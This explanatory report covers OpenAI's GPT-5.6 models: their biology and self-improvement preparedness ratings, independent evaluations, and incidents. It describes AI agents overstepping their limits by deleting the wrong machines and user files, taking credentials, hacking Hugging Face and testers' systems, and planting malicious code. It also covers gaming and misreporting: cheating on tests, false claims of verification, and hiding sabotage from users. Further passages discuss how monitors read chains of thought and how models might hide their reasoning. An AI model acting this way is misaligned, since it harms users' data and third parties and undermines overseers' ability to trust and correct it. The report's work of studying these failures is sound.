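The counterpart for scientists is Trusted Access for Biology Research, which OpenAI developed from its Life Science program. It is for organizations whose mission includes the kind of research they propose. Approved uses include developing vaccines, diagnosing diseases and analyzing genetic data. Members can get help with some laboratory work that OpenAI blocks for the public because it could also be useful for making weapons. OpenAI still blocks the most dangerous categories for everyone.

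OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organization to have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff and a named person responsible for them. The organization must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects any misuse of its access. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if misuse of its access leads to claims from others, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to do so.

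A university or drug company may already have most of this in place, but a small laboratory may not. Csernab thought the program was open only to people in the United States, or at least hard for individuals to join. OpenAI's listed requirements do not mention the United States, but they include an organizational affiliation, so an independent researcher has no obvious way to join. People who replied on the forum only referred csernab to the application form.

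### Has anyone misused GPT-5.6 since the launch?

There appears to be no confirmed public case of an outsider using GPT-5.6 to carry out a major cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. This is only mildly reassuring, because victims rarely know which AI model helped their attacker, and OpenAI has to rely largely on its own monitoring to notice misuse.

OpenAI said it would run automated attacks on the safeguards as long as the models were in use, and would reproduce and fix any jailbreaks that people reported. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the July post on the attack model of that name, notes that the commonly used robustness tests were already too easy for the company's latest models. The versions of Sol and Luna that OpenAI put into ChatGPT in August have the same safeguards as the July models.

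The July attack on Hugging Face is the most serious known incident involving Sol, but it provides little evidence of how well these protections work. It happened during a test for which OpenAI had switched off the public version's cybersecurity safeguards.

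## What did the tests find on biology and on AI doing AI research?

OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. The biology rating is a precaution based mostly on written tests of laboratory knowledge. The self-improvement rating is harder for outsiders to check, because the text of OpenAI's July system card gives no pass marks for the tests behind it.

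### Biology

A model reaches High in this area if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole engineering process without people.

OpenAI built its biology tests around two assumptions. The first is that a novice's main obstacle is laboratory work, especially tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists gain from doing a procedure and rarely write down. The second is that designing the pathogen is an important obstacle to creating a new threat. OpenAI also uses the biology results to rate chemical risk because it reasons that biological threats could be more severe, so little direct evidence supports the chemical half of the rating.

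The table shows the best published GPT-5.6 score on each test. The last two scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), because the July card reports only that Sol was below the threshold.

| Threshold | Test | What the model has to do | Pass mark | GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Virology troubleshooting | Work out what is true of a virus experiment | 31% | 55.5% (Sol) |
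| High | ProtocolQA | Fix errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 43.5% (Sol) |
| High | Tacit knowledge | Answer questions on unwritten know-how | 80% | 84.1% (Terra) |
| High | TroubleshootingBench | Fix errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.0% (Sol) |
| Critical | Virus packaging | Predict how well altered virus shells package | 0.600 | 0.529 (Sol) |
| Critical | Protein binding | Pick out the protein that binds to a target | 30% | 7.6% (Sol) |
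| Critical | DNA design | Beat a free design tool at making DNA that certain proteins bind to | 90% | 13.7% (Sol) |

The models passed three of the four tests for High and none of the three for Critical.

#### Two tests and their expert baselines

The virology test has 350 questions. Each describes a laboratory situation and lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six virology experts averaged 22.1% on the test. OpenAI set the pass mark at 31%, roughly the score needed to rank in the top fifth of those experts. Sol scored 55.5%, two and a half times the experts' average.

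ProtocolQA has 108 questions. Each presents a common published procedure with a serious error added, describes the failed result and asks the model for a fix in its own words. OpenAI gave the test to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience, and again set the threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, which was 54%. Sol scored 43.5%, below the threshold.

Oddly, Sol failed this test but passed TroubleshootingBench, which uses procedures that are not available online. Part of the reason may be that the pass mark for TroubleshootingBench comes from the scores of only 12 experts. With groups this small, one or two unusually good scientists can move the pass mark by several points.

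#### Why the High rating is a precaution

OpenAI warned that two of the three tests the models passed may be saturated, meaning they no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. The best GPT-5.6 score on each was lower than GPT-5.5's. Terra's 84.1% on tacit knowledge is an upper limit, because OpenAI counted every refusal as correct to avoid underestimating the model.

A more basic problem is that a model that can answer questions about an experiment may not be able to get a beginner through one. OpenAI said that further studies in real laboratories might change its conclusion. Until then, it is safer to treat the models as High, because if that turns out to be wrong, the result is extra safeguards and some blocked research.

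#### SecureBio's assessment

The nonprofit SecureBio, which works on catastrophic biological risks, tested Sol before its release with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. Sol scored higher than any human expert on each of the four knowledge tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, as earlier OpenAI models had. Its largest gain was in niche knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, where it scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5.

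Sol was also good at longer practical tasks. It rebuilt biological AI tools from the papers that described them, recovering 82% of the original performance on average. In protein design, it did at least as well as any other model on the tasks it accepted, but it refused to do the highest-level planning.

SecureBio also tested a "railfree" version of Sol, which has no learned habit of refusing. This version set a record on a test of evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Its approach was already known and would be inconvenient in practice. The ordinary version of Sol refused the task.

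According to OpenAI's summary, SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.6 could give "substantial uplift to some actors", including laboratory experts with little computational experience. Uplift is how much a tool adds to what someone could already do. Sol still had important weaknesses in judgment, communication and decisions involving risk, and SecureBio's scientists found that it needed human input.

This finding falls between OpenAI's two thresholds. High covers help for novices, and Critical covers new threats or work done without human involvement. Neither covers an expert who gets help with a known threat, although OpenAI plans its safeguards with such experts in mind. A model could therefore become considerably more useful to a malicious expert without a change in its rating.

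That makes the safeguards important, and SecureBio's result for them was worse than OpenAI's own. After the limited preview began, SecureBio found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

### AI research

AI companies use their models to build the next ones. If each model speeds up work on its successor, progress could keep accelerating, a process called recursive self-improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* says this could in theory cause an explosion in capability. Even a milder speed-up would leave less time to test each model and prepare safeguards before the next one arrived.

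Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High if its impact is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research.

#### The new test suite

OpenAI replaced much of its self-improvement testing for GPT-5.6. It dropped one older test because models were scoring near the maximum, and another because some of its problems proved unsolvable under the test conditions. The new suite has five parts, and OpenAI's launch post gives scores for four of them, along with a combined index.

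| Test | What the model has to do | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find real bugs in OpenAI's experiments | 68.3% | 67.8% | 50.8% | 50% |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | 61.1% | 49.2% | 22.4% | 29.3% |
| NanoGPT | Speed up the training of a small language model | 9.69% | 14.5% | 1.66% | 2.65% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small existing model in five hours | 50.3% | 51.5% | 29.6% | 38.8% |
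| RSI Index | Combined score | 57.9% | 56.3% | 41.9% | 41.7% |

The fifth part, MLE-Bench Revised, consists of 72 problems based on public machine-learning competitions.

The debugging test is the closest to ordinary research work. It uses 41 bugs that took experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to solve. Some of the tasks ask the model to rediscover bad behavior by an AI model without being told what to look for. Sol's score corresponds to solving 28 of the 41 bugs. This skill could save a lot of time, because a bug can waste an expensive experiment.

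In the NanoGPT test, the model gets one high-end AI chip and a training program to speed up, and is scored on the share of training time it removes. If the original run took 100 minutes, it would take about 90 minutes with Sol's average score, about 85 with Terra's, and about 28 with the best human solution, which scores 72.38%. The models scored several times higher than GPT-5.5 but still far below the best human solution.

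Terra also beat Sol on PostTrainBench Lite, though by just over a point. A score of 0 means the small model being trained did not improve, and 100% means it matched the version its own developer had fine-tuned. OpenAI found that its models tended to reuse a few familiar strategies. At higher effort settings, they sometimes tuned the small model too narrowly to the test, which made the results worse. OpenAI did not explain why the cheaper Terra did better on NanoGPT.

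These are small, well-defined tasks with a clear score. OpenAI pointed out that the NanoGPT test does not show that a model could design and run the training of a leading model, which involves choosing what to try and which risks to take with a very large budget.

#### How OpenAI used GPT-5.6 itself

In the launch post, OpenAI called GPT-5.6 its "strongest model yet for accelerating AI research". During internal testing, average daily output tokens per active researcher reached more than twice the GPT-5.5 peak. Over six months, the share of research computing used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold, and agents' token use grew about 22-fold.

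The 100-fold figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because a share cannot exceed 100% and this one must therefore have started at 1% or less. OpenAI did not publish the starting or ending share, but it could have risen from 0.1% to 10%, for example.

OpenAI acknowledged that these figures do not measure research progress on their own. Tokens are an input to research, like electricity or laboratory supplies. A researcher may use twice as many because the model is doing twice as much useful work, or because it tries more approaches that fail, runs at a higher effort setting or has several agents working on one problem. Even an increase in finished code might not speed up discoveries much if researchers have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

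The token count could also understate the change. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 needs fewer tokens than its predecessor for many tasks, so twice as many tokens might mean more than twice as much work. Either way, results are better evidence than usage. Sol's rewriting of low-level code, which helped cut the cost of serving the models by 20%, is a small example of a measurable gain.

#### The training of Luna

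In OpenAI's most striking example, Sol carried out Luna's post-training, the stage that shapes a model's skills and behavior after its initial training on large amounts of text. A researcher gave Sol a short, loosely worded instruction to find suitable settings, choose the chips, start the training and check that it was running. OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said that "the automated researcher is pretty close", according to The Decoder.

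Jason Liu, another OpenAI employee, later gave a more modest account, saying that most of the settings came from Sol's own post-training and that Sol's job was to adapt them to a smaller model and run the process. Liu still called it "a huge deal" because the work would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

Saving two experienced people two weeks is roughly what a good engineering assistant would do, which is close to the framework's description of High. The example is consistent with OpenAI's rating, because one successful job does not show that every researcher was getting help this good. But it does suggest that Sol was closer to the threshold than "below High" implies.

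### How far can OpenAI's own thresholds be trusted?

OpenAI chose the tests, set the pass marks and decided what the results meant. In biology, outsiders can at least see the pass marks and how OpenAI set them. For protein binding and DNA design, it based them on a survey of 20 independent experts and the judgment of its own specialists.

Even so, OpenAI acknowledged flaws in both tests and retired them in September. In the protein test, the model was not supposed to know that exactly one of the five candidates was correct, but some unfinished versions of Astra worked this out from the name of a setting in the test software. The DNA test compared the model's designs with another AI system's predictions instead of with laboratory results, so a model could score well by copying that system's mistakes.

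Two of the three tests that had ruled out a Critical rating for GPT-5.6 were therefore weaker than they appeared in July. The conclusion has held up better, because Sol also scored well below the mark on new tests that OpenAI based on unpublished laboratory data. For instance, it scored 0.30 on predicting how small changes affect a human protein, against a mark of 0.60. OpenAI admits that setting marks for the new tests is difficult, and calls them preliminary.

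The published case is weaker for self-improvement. OpenAI defines High by a model's effect on the company's researchers, but the tests measure separate tasks, and the July card does not explain what combination of scores would show that every researcher had a capable assistant. The only indication came in September, when OpenAI wrote that Astra's 78.05% on the debugging test was still below its threshold for High.

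Outside evidence does not fill this gap. METR judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but that is the standard for the Critical level, and a model could fall far short of it and still reach High. Sol's cheating had also made METR's main measurement unreliable, so METR had to rely on other test results and information from OpenAI. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

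In *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, a review in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that "the goalposts keep moving" on self-improvement, but he saw an incremental gain of about the size he had expected. He thought a High rating was probably right for biology. He also suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic run their tests on each other's models. This would make the scores easier to interpret, though each company would still decide what counted as High.

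The complaint about shifting standards is fair, but there was a good reason to change the tests. A test that every new model passes is useless for spotting the next dangerous one. If OpenAI had published the new thresholds before it tested GPT-5.6, readers would know it had not chosen them to fit the results.

### How did OpenAI rate its later models?

OpenAI gave the August versions of Sol and Luna the same ratings as the July ones. The self-improvement rating first changed in November, when OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

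| Model | Release in 2026 | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July | High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, new versions | August | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | High | High |

OpenAI therefore went from a flagship model rated below High to one rated High in just over four months. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also separates the tests that count toward a High rating in self-improvement from those that are only informative. The July card had made this distinction for cybersecurity but not for AI research.

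## Does GPT-5.6 Sol stay within what its users ask?

Someone at OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Virtual machines are simulated computers running on a company's servers. Sol looked in one place, didn't find those names, and turned to machines 5, 6 and 7 instead without checking with the user. It shut down programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol stopped after the user objected, and acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone.

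OpenAI described this case in its July system card. Most of the time Sol did what people asked and no more, but in programming work it seriously overstepped more often than GPT-5.5 did. It also cheated so much in METR's tests that METR could not reliably measure its abilities.

OpenAI gave two other examples from its staff's use of the model. In one, Sol edited a draft research report to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. When the user challenged this, Sol found that its script had filled in the expected answer. In the other, the user had asked Sol to keep a job running on a remote computer, but the job could not read its files. Sol searched hidden folders for saved login credentials, copied them to the remote computer and restarted the job. The user had not given it permission to look for credentials or move them.

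### How often did Sol overstep?

An AI monitor at OpenAI reads the model's work, including its chain of thought, and grades any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Most cases are minor, such as the model overstating its confidence or how well a task went. Level 3 covers actions a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Examples include deleting cloud data without approval, switching off a monitoring system and uploading private data to an unapproved service.

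Level 4 is for actions that are part of a broader plan against what people intended. OpenAI has not seen Sol do anything at this level. Only artificial cases that OpenAI used to check the monitor have triggered a Level 4 rating.

#### Replaying old conversations

To estimate these rates before the release, OpenAI used the new model to replay past conversations. For ordinary ChatGPT use, it took real conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last answer and had Sol write a new one. Software then labeled the new answers. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models.

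Programming sessions are harder to replay because an agent's commands change files and other systems. If Sol runs a different command from the one GPT-5.5 ran, the original session has no record of the result. OpenAI therefore had another AI model simulate a plausible result for each command. That model had access to the code as it was during the original session and a record of earlier commands and their results.

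To check how realistic the replays were, OpenAI showed Sol pairs of sessions, one original and one replayed, and asked which was real. Sol picked the replay 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

#### The results

In the replayed programming sessions, Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. The highest value in OpenAI's chart of these actions is 0.00251, or about one in 400, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Transformer described this as a share of coding tasks, but OpenAI graded only the final turn of each replayed session, and a task with many turns gives the model more chances to overstep.

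At a rate of one in 400, a programmer who gave Sol 20 instructions a day would run into a serious case about once every 20 working days. However, OpenAI's staff may not be typical users, because they often use the highest effort settings. OpenAI cautioned that the results are more useful for judging risk inside the company than for predicting what customers will see.

The increase itself is probably real, because OpenAI saw one of similar size when it monitored its employees' actual use of Sol.

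OpenAI's simulations of ordinary ChatGPT conversations showed the opposite trend. They predicted that Sol would misreport whether it had finished its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5, and hide its uncertainty 10% less often. These predictions are rough. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI reduced this problem by comparing one simulation with another, but it also tested many kinds of misbehavior without adjusting for differences that arise by chance.

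Sol was therefore more honest about its work in chat but more likely to overstep as a programming agent, where its tools let it do more damage.

### Why does persistence cause overreach?

OpenAI attributes the problem to eagerness and a loose reading of instructions. Sol tends to act as if anything the user has not clearly forbidden is allowed. When something blocks the task, it keeps looking for workarounds, some of which involve other people's files or credentials.

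The persistence that lets Sol work for hours without help is also part of why it oversteps, and the virtual machine case fits this explanation well. A less persistent agent would have stopped and reported that it could not find the three machines. OpenAI found that the effect could be stronger when the developer's instructions told the model to keep going, and suspected that high effort settings also contributed.

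The false research report is harder to explain as eagerness to help, because the user wanted a verified equation, and a false claim of verification is worse than an unfinished job. But an agent rewarded in training for finished work could learn to make unfinished work look finished, especially if the people or software grading it do not always notice.

OpenAI advises supervising Sol when it writes code, particularly on long tasks. Transformer objected that people who are not programmers may not recognize a mistake until it has caused damage, and that companies sell agents on the promise that nobody has to watch them.

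### METR's three answers

METR usually summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon. A model with a four-hour time horizon succeeds in about half its attempts at tasks that would take a skilled person four hours.

Sol repeatedly got around METR's test tasks instead of doing them. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

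METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, with very different results:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR did not trust any of these numbers. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate Sol, because it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives Sol credit for finding the answers and produces a figure far beyond the range the tests can measure.

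Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The resulting confidence interval extends up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

The test was already near its limit before Sol. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Sol would rank below Mythos Preview on the lowest of METR's three estimates and far above it on the other two.

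METR concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend in AI progress that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research work.

#### Does a high cheating rate mean a worse model?

Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model in METR's setup, but METR noted that the wording of the tasks and the instructions around them can affect the rate. OpenAI suggested that the cheating might reflect both better instruction following and training for persistence. Training for persistence is the more convincing explanation, because a model that follows instructions well should also follow the ones that rule out shortcuts.

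UK AISI's hacking tests did not single Sol out in the same way. OpenAI's system card reports that Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 15%. Twelve days later, UK AISI published figures that put the two models in the opposite order, as The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports:

| Model | Test runs with attempted cheating |
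|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The two sets of figures may come from different samples or different versions of the software that detects cheating. The reversal probably doesn't mean much. UK AISI did 475 runs with GPT-5.4, and if it did about as many with the other models, a gap of one or two points could easily be chance. In these tests, Sol cheated about as often as its predecessor and more often than Anthropic's models.

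UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and attributed differences in that rate largely to training methods. Its figures are lower limits because the software can miss cases of cheating. The institute also reviews test records by hand so that cheating doesn't inflate the scores it publishes, and it knew of no case of a model cheating undetected.

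In a more serious incident, UK AISI accidentally set up a hacking task that was impossible to solve, and Sol kept trying. It wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. Nothing leaked or broke, but UK AISI said the attempt could have worked against a less secure system.

### Is open misbehavior a good sign?

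METR found the cheating partly reassuring because Sol's misbehavior was easy to see, OpenAI's monitoring caught it, and OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company. METR reasoned that the same methods would probably also catch worse behavior, such as a model systematically seeking power or only pretending to share its developer's aims.

It particularly credited OpenAI for not training the model against its chain of thought. If a company punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them and still act on them.

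This reassurance is limited because catching many clumsy violations doesn't show how many subtle ones the monitors miss. METR acknowledged a version of this problem when it said it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. Some of the incidents OpenAI shared already suggested efforts to avoid detection, including the current model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

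METR added that nobody can settle the question with ordinary tests before a release. That would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

#### How independent was METR?

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company's reviewers would check for confidential information but not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR said the review led to no changes in its conclusions or tone.

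METR disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The result on cheating is the easiest part of the post to trust, because METR ran the tests itself and the result was unflattering to OpenAI and appeared before the public launch. METR's confidence in OpenAI's monitoring is weaker evidence, because it depends on incidents that OpenAI had noticed and chosen to share. METR also needs the cooperation of AI companies to do this work. In July, OpenAI brought METR in again, with the research group Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior in the Hugging Face attack.

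### Does Sol sabotage work or hide its abilities?

Overreach differs from sabotage, which means deliberately working against the user. In the virtual machine case, Sol was trying to do the user's task but did it badly. Sabotage would be especially dangerous in AI safety research.

UK AISI tested Sol for sabotage by having it act as an AI safety researcher. When nothing in the task prompted sabotage, the institute found no confirmed case of it, and Sol never refused to help. In another test, the institute placed Sol partway through a task in which sabotage had already begun. Sol actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of cases, the same rate as GPT-5.5. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 2%.

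In 76% of those few cases, Sol discussed the sabotage in its chain of thought but did not mention it to the user. UK AISI had access to Sol's full reasoning but not to that of the two older models, so comparisons that depend on the reasoning are uncertain.

Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception and scheming, also found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier OpenAI models. In one test for sandbagging (doing badly on purpose to hide an ability), Apollo gave Sol a reason to answer questions incorrectly, but Sol's accuracy did not fall.

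#### The problem of knowing it is a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Sol showed signs of recognizing UK AISI's sabotage tests in 3.2% of the unprompted cases and 9% of those where sabotage had already begun.

Apollo found that Sol voiced awareness of being in a test of alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend) in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognized fewer tests, which would make its good results more believable, or it may have recognized them just as often but written about it less. Apollo's data do not show which.

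Sol's guesses about tests were often wrong. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, it completely misunderstood the purpose in about 70% of samples. A model trying to give testers what they want can therefore produce a strange result because it has misjudged what they want.

OpenAI studied a broader behavior that it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Sol did this slightly more than GPT-5.5 across a set of tests, especially in programming tasks that were impossible to complete. This is consistent with Apollo's result, because a model can reason about a grader without mentioning that it is in an alignment test.

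Metagaming can make test results misleading in either direction. A model may behave well only because it expects someone to check, or act carelessly because it thinks the situation is a harmless exercise. OpenAI found almost no metagaming in its replayed conversations, which is a good reason to give results from those conversations more weight than results from artificial tests.

But OpenAI looked for metagaming by reading what Sol wrote. On some tests, written metagaming fell considerably during training, and OpenAI warned that such reasoning may not always remain visible.

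### What can monitors learn from the chain of thought?

If an agent copies a file of passwords, the action alone may not show a monitor whether the user asked for it. The agent's chain of thought might show that it was looking for a way around a restriction. For this reason, monitors that can read a model's reasoning usually do much better than those that see only its actions.

OpenAI scored monitors on how many bad cases they caught and how many harmless ones they correctly let through. A monitor that flagged everything would score zero. On average, Sol's reasoning was about as useful to monitors as GPT-5.5's, but the results varied from test to test:

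- When Sol planned to delete or overwrite a user's work, it described the plan more explicitly than GPT-5.5, so monitors caught more cases.
- When its tools were broken, Sol often planned to be open about the problem but then presented unverified work as finished in its answer. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed this.
- When a user suggested an answer to a moral question, Sol was less likely than GPT-5.5 to write that the suggestion had influenced it.

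Monitors therefore need to compare the reasoning with the final answer. Either of them can look fine alone.

UK AISI reached a similar conclusion after asking Sol for impossibly good results on machine-learning tasks. Sol sometimes appeared to take more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to get past checks it expected. It often described its methods as cheating while reasoning, then played them down or left them out when summarizing the work for the user.

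#### When the reasoning reveals nothing

In UK AISI's July study of cheating, the models tested often did not mention their cheating in their chain of thought. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Some of these answers may have reflected honest misunderstandings of the rules. UK AISI concluded that neither self-reports nor the chain of thought is a robust way to detect cheating.

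This is compatible with the finding that reasoning helps monitors. The reasoning contains evidence that the actions lack, but a company that relied on the reasoning alone would miss many cases.

#### Can Sol disguise its reasoning?

Monitoring would be much less useful if a model could reshape its chain of thought to look innocent. OpenAI tests for this with more than 13,000 tasks, each of which gives the model a problem and a rule for its reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. A low score is good, because a model that cannot follow such simple rules would probably also struggle to hide a plan.

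In chains of thought about 5,000 tokens long, Sol followed the rule 1.3% of the time. GPT-5.4 had managed 0.7% and GPT-5.5 only 0.4%. Terra's control was low, like that of earlier models. OpenAI said it was investigating why Sol's control had increased.

The test measures whether a model can control its reasoning when someone openly asks it to, so it doesn't show whether Sol would try to hide anything. Sol's score was about three times GPT-5.5's, but it still failed in nearly 99 of 100 attempts. UK AISI also found that Sol had some ability to control its reasoning, but found no evidence that this currently made monitoring useless.

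Another danger is a model that can do difficult work without writing down its reasoning. UK AISI estimated that, without a visible chain of thought, Sol could solve math problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, up from 2.3 minutes for GPT-5.5. This was below the trend that Redwood Research had estimated for the best public models. Sol could therefore do only short pieces of reasoning that a monitor could not see.

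### What happened to users' files?

Within a week of the public launch, users reported that Sol had deleted their data. Matt Shumer, a technology investor, said it had erased almost all the files on his Mac. The software developer Bruno Lemos said it had deleted his entire production database, the live data behind a working product, according to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*.

Joey Kudish, another developer, said Sol completed his task correctly and then started a cleanup he had not requested. Sol passed a wrong or incomplete file location to a second agent, which began deleting files from his home directory, the folder that holds his personal files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reported that he recovered them from backups.

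On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, responded to "a handful of reports" of deletions in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). He said the deletions most often happened when people gave Codex full access to their computer, ran it without a sandbox (a barrier that limits which files a program can touch), and left off auto-review, the automated check on risky actions.

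In these cases, Sol tried to create a temporary workspace by changing $HOME, a setting that tells programs where to find the user's home directory. It then mistakenly deleted the home directory itself. Techzine noted that this would explain how a user could lose nearly everything on a Mac.

OpenAI called this an "honest mistake" by the model but said it should not happen even with full access on. The company promised extra safeguards, clearer guidance toward safer settings and a report on what went wrong, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

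The $HOME error doesn't obviously explain a deleted database, and it explains only part of what happened to Kudish. Sol got the file location wrong by mistake, but it had also added the cleanup to the job, much as it had with the virtual machines.

OpenAI had some warning of the problem, since Sol scored slightly lower for preserving users' changes. In his review of the system card, Mowshowitz called this "a scary place to see performance going backwards". He approved of training caution into the model, but the score suggests that the training did not fully replace the earlier written warnings.

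A handful of public reports cannot show how often Sol deleted files, because millions of people used Codex and most who had no trouble would not have posted about it. But according to the reports, even a rare error can destroy years of work. Anyone giving an agent access to important files can reduce this risk by keeping the sandbox on and having a backup that the agent cannot reach.

### Overreach outside the company's own tests

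In late July, UK AISI discovered that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organizations on the internet. The institute had run the test 122 times using seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cybersecurity filters off. It found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, according to its *Incident Report*.

Sol was responsible for two of them, both in one of its 35 runs, and Claude Mythos 5 for the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

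The conditions encouraged this behavior. Errors in some instructions led agents to believe they could not solve the task within its limits, and nobody had told them not to contact real people. UK AISI said it could not be sure when the agents understood that their actions were real. But some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

The incident suggests that Sol was less prone than Mythos 5 to this kind of overreach, although one test is not enough to rank the models in general. It also shows that persistence was causing similar trouble in a competitor's model. OpenAI's most serious case was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which an unreleased research model, not Sol, played the main part.

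OpenAI said in July that reducing overreach was a major focus of its research for future models. But on 28 September, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, released that month, carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In such an attack, an intruder tampers with software to attack the people who rely on it.

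## What part did GPT-5.6 Sol play in the attack on Hugging Face?

GPT-5.6 Sol played a minor part. Early reports named it, but OpenAI's unreleased research model, IM1, drove the attack. Sol agents reproduced one exploit against Hugging Face's servers and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

Hugging Face's site for AI models and datasets also lets developers keep data and code private. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The agents collected credentials for other internal systems, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data.

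Hugging Face identified five affected customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to benchmark tasks and solutions. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns that this figure covers only customer content. The agents also reached an internal database and several production clusters (groups of linked servers). Hugging Face's first disclosure, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or apps on its site.

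### What the Sol agents did

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models "including GPT‑5.6 Sol and an even more capable pre-release model". Sol was the only model it named, and early coverage such as The Next Web's *OpenAI Confirms Its AI Broke Out of a Sandbox* featured it prominently. A week later, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that Altman was in Washington to push for the rollout of his latest model, "which just hacked into Hugging Face". OpenAI said the same day that no model planned for upcoming release had helped exploit Hugging Face.

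IM1 is similar in scale to Sol. OpenAI trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a small number of employees used it, and the company never intended to release it.

OpenAI's technical report lists what individual Sol agents did:

- One confirmed that some exposed Hugging Face logins worked and created a new repository on the site.
- One reproduced an exploit that another agent had already used, and ran code on a Hugging Face server. It obtained temporary credentials, but its attempts to get broader access failed.
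- One copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one.
- One read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating AI models, using a credential it had found on the agents' message board.
- One used an exposed login to add a label to a repository at another company.

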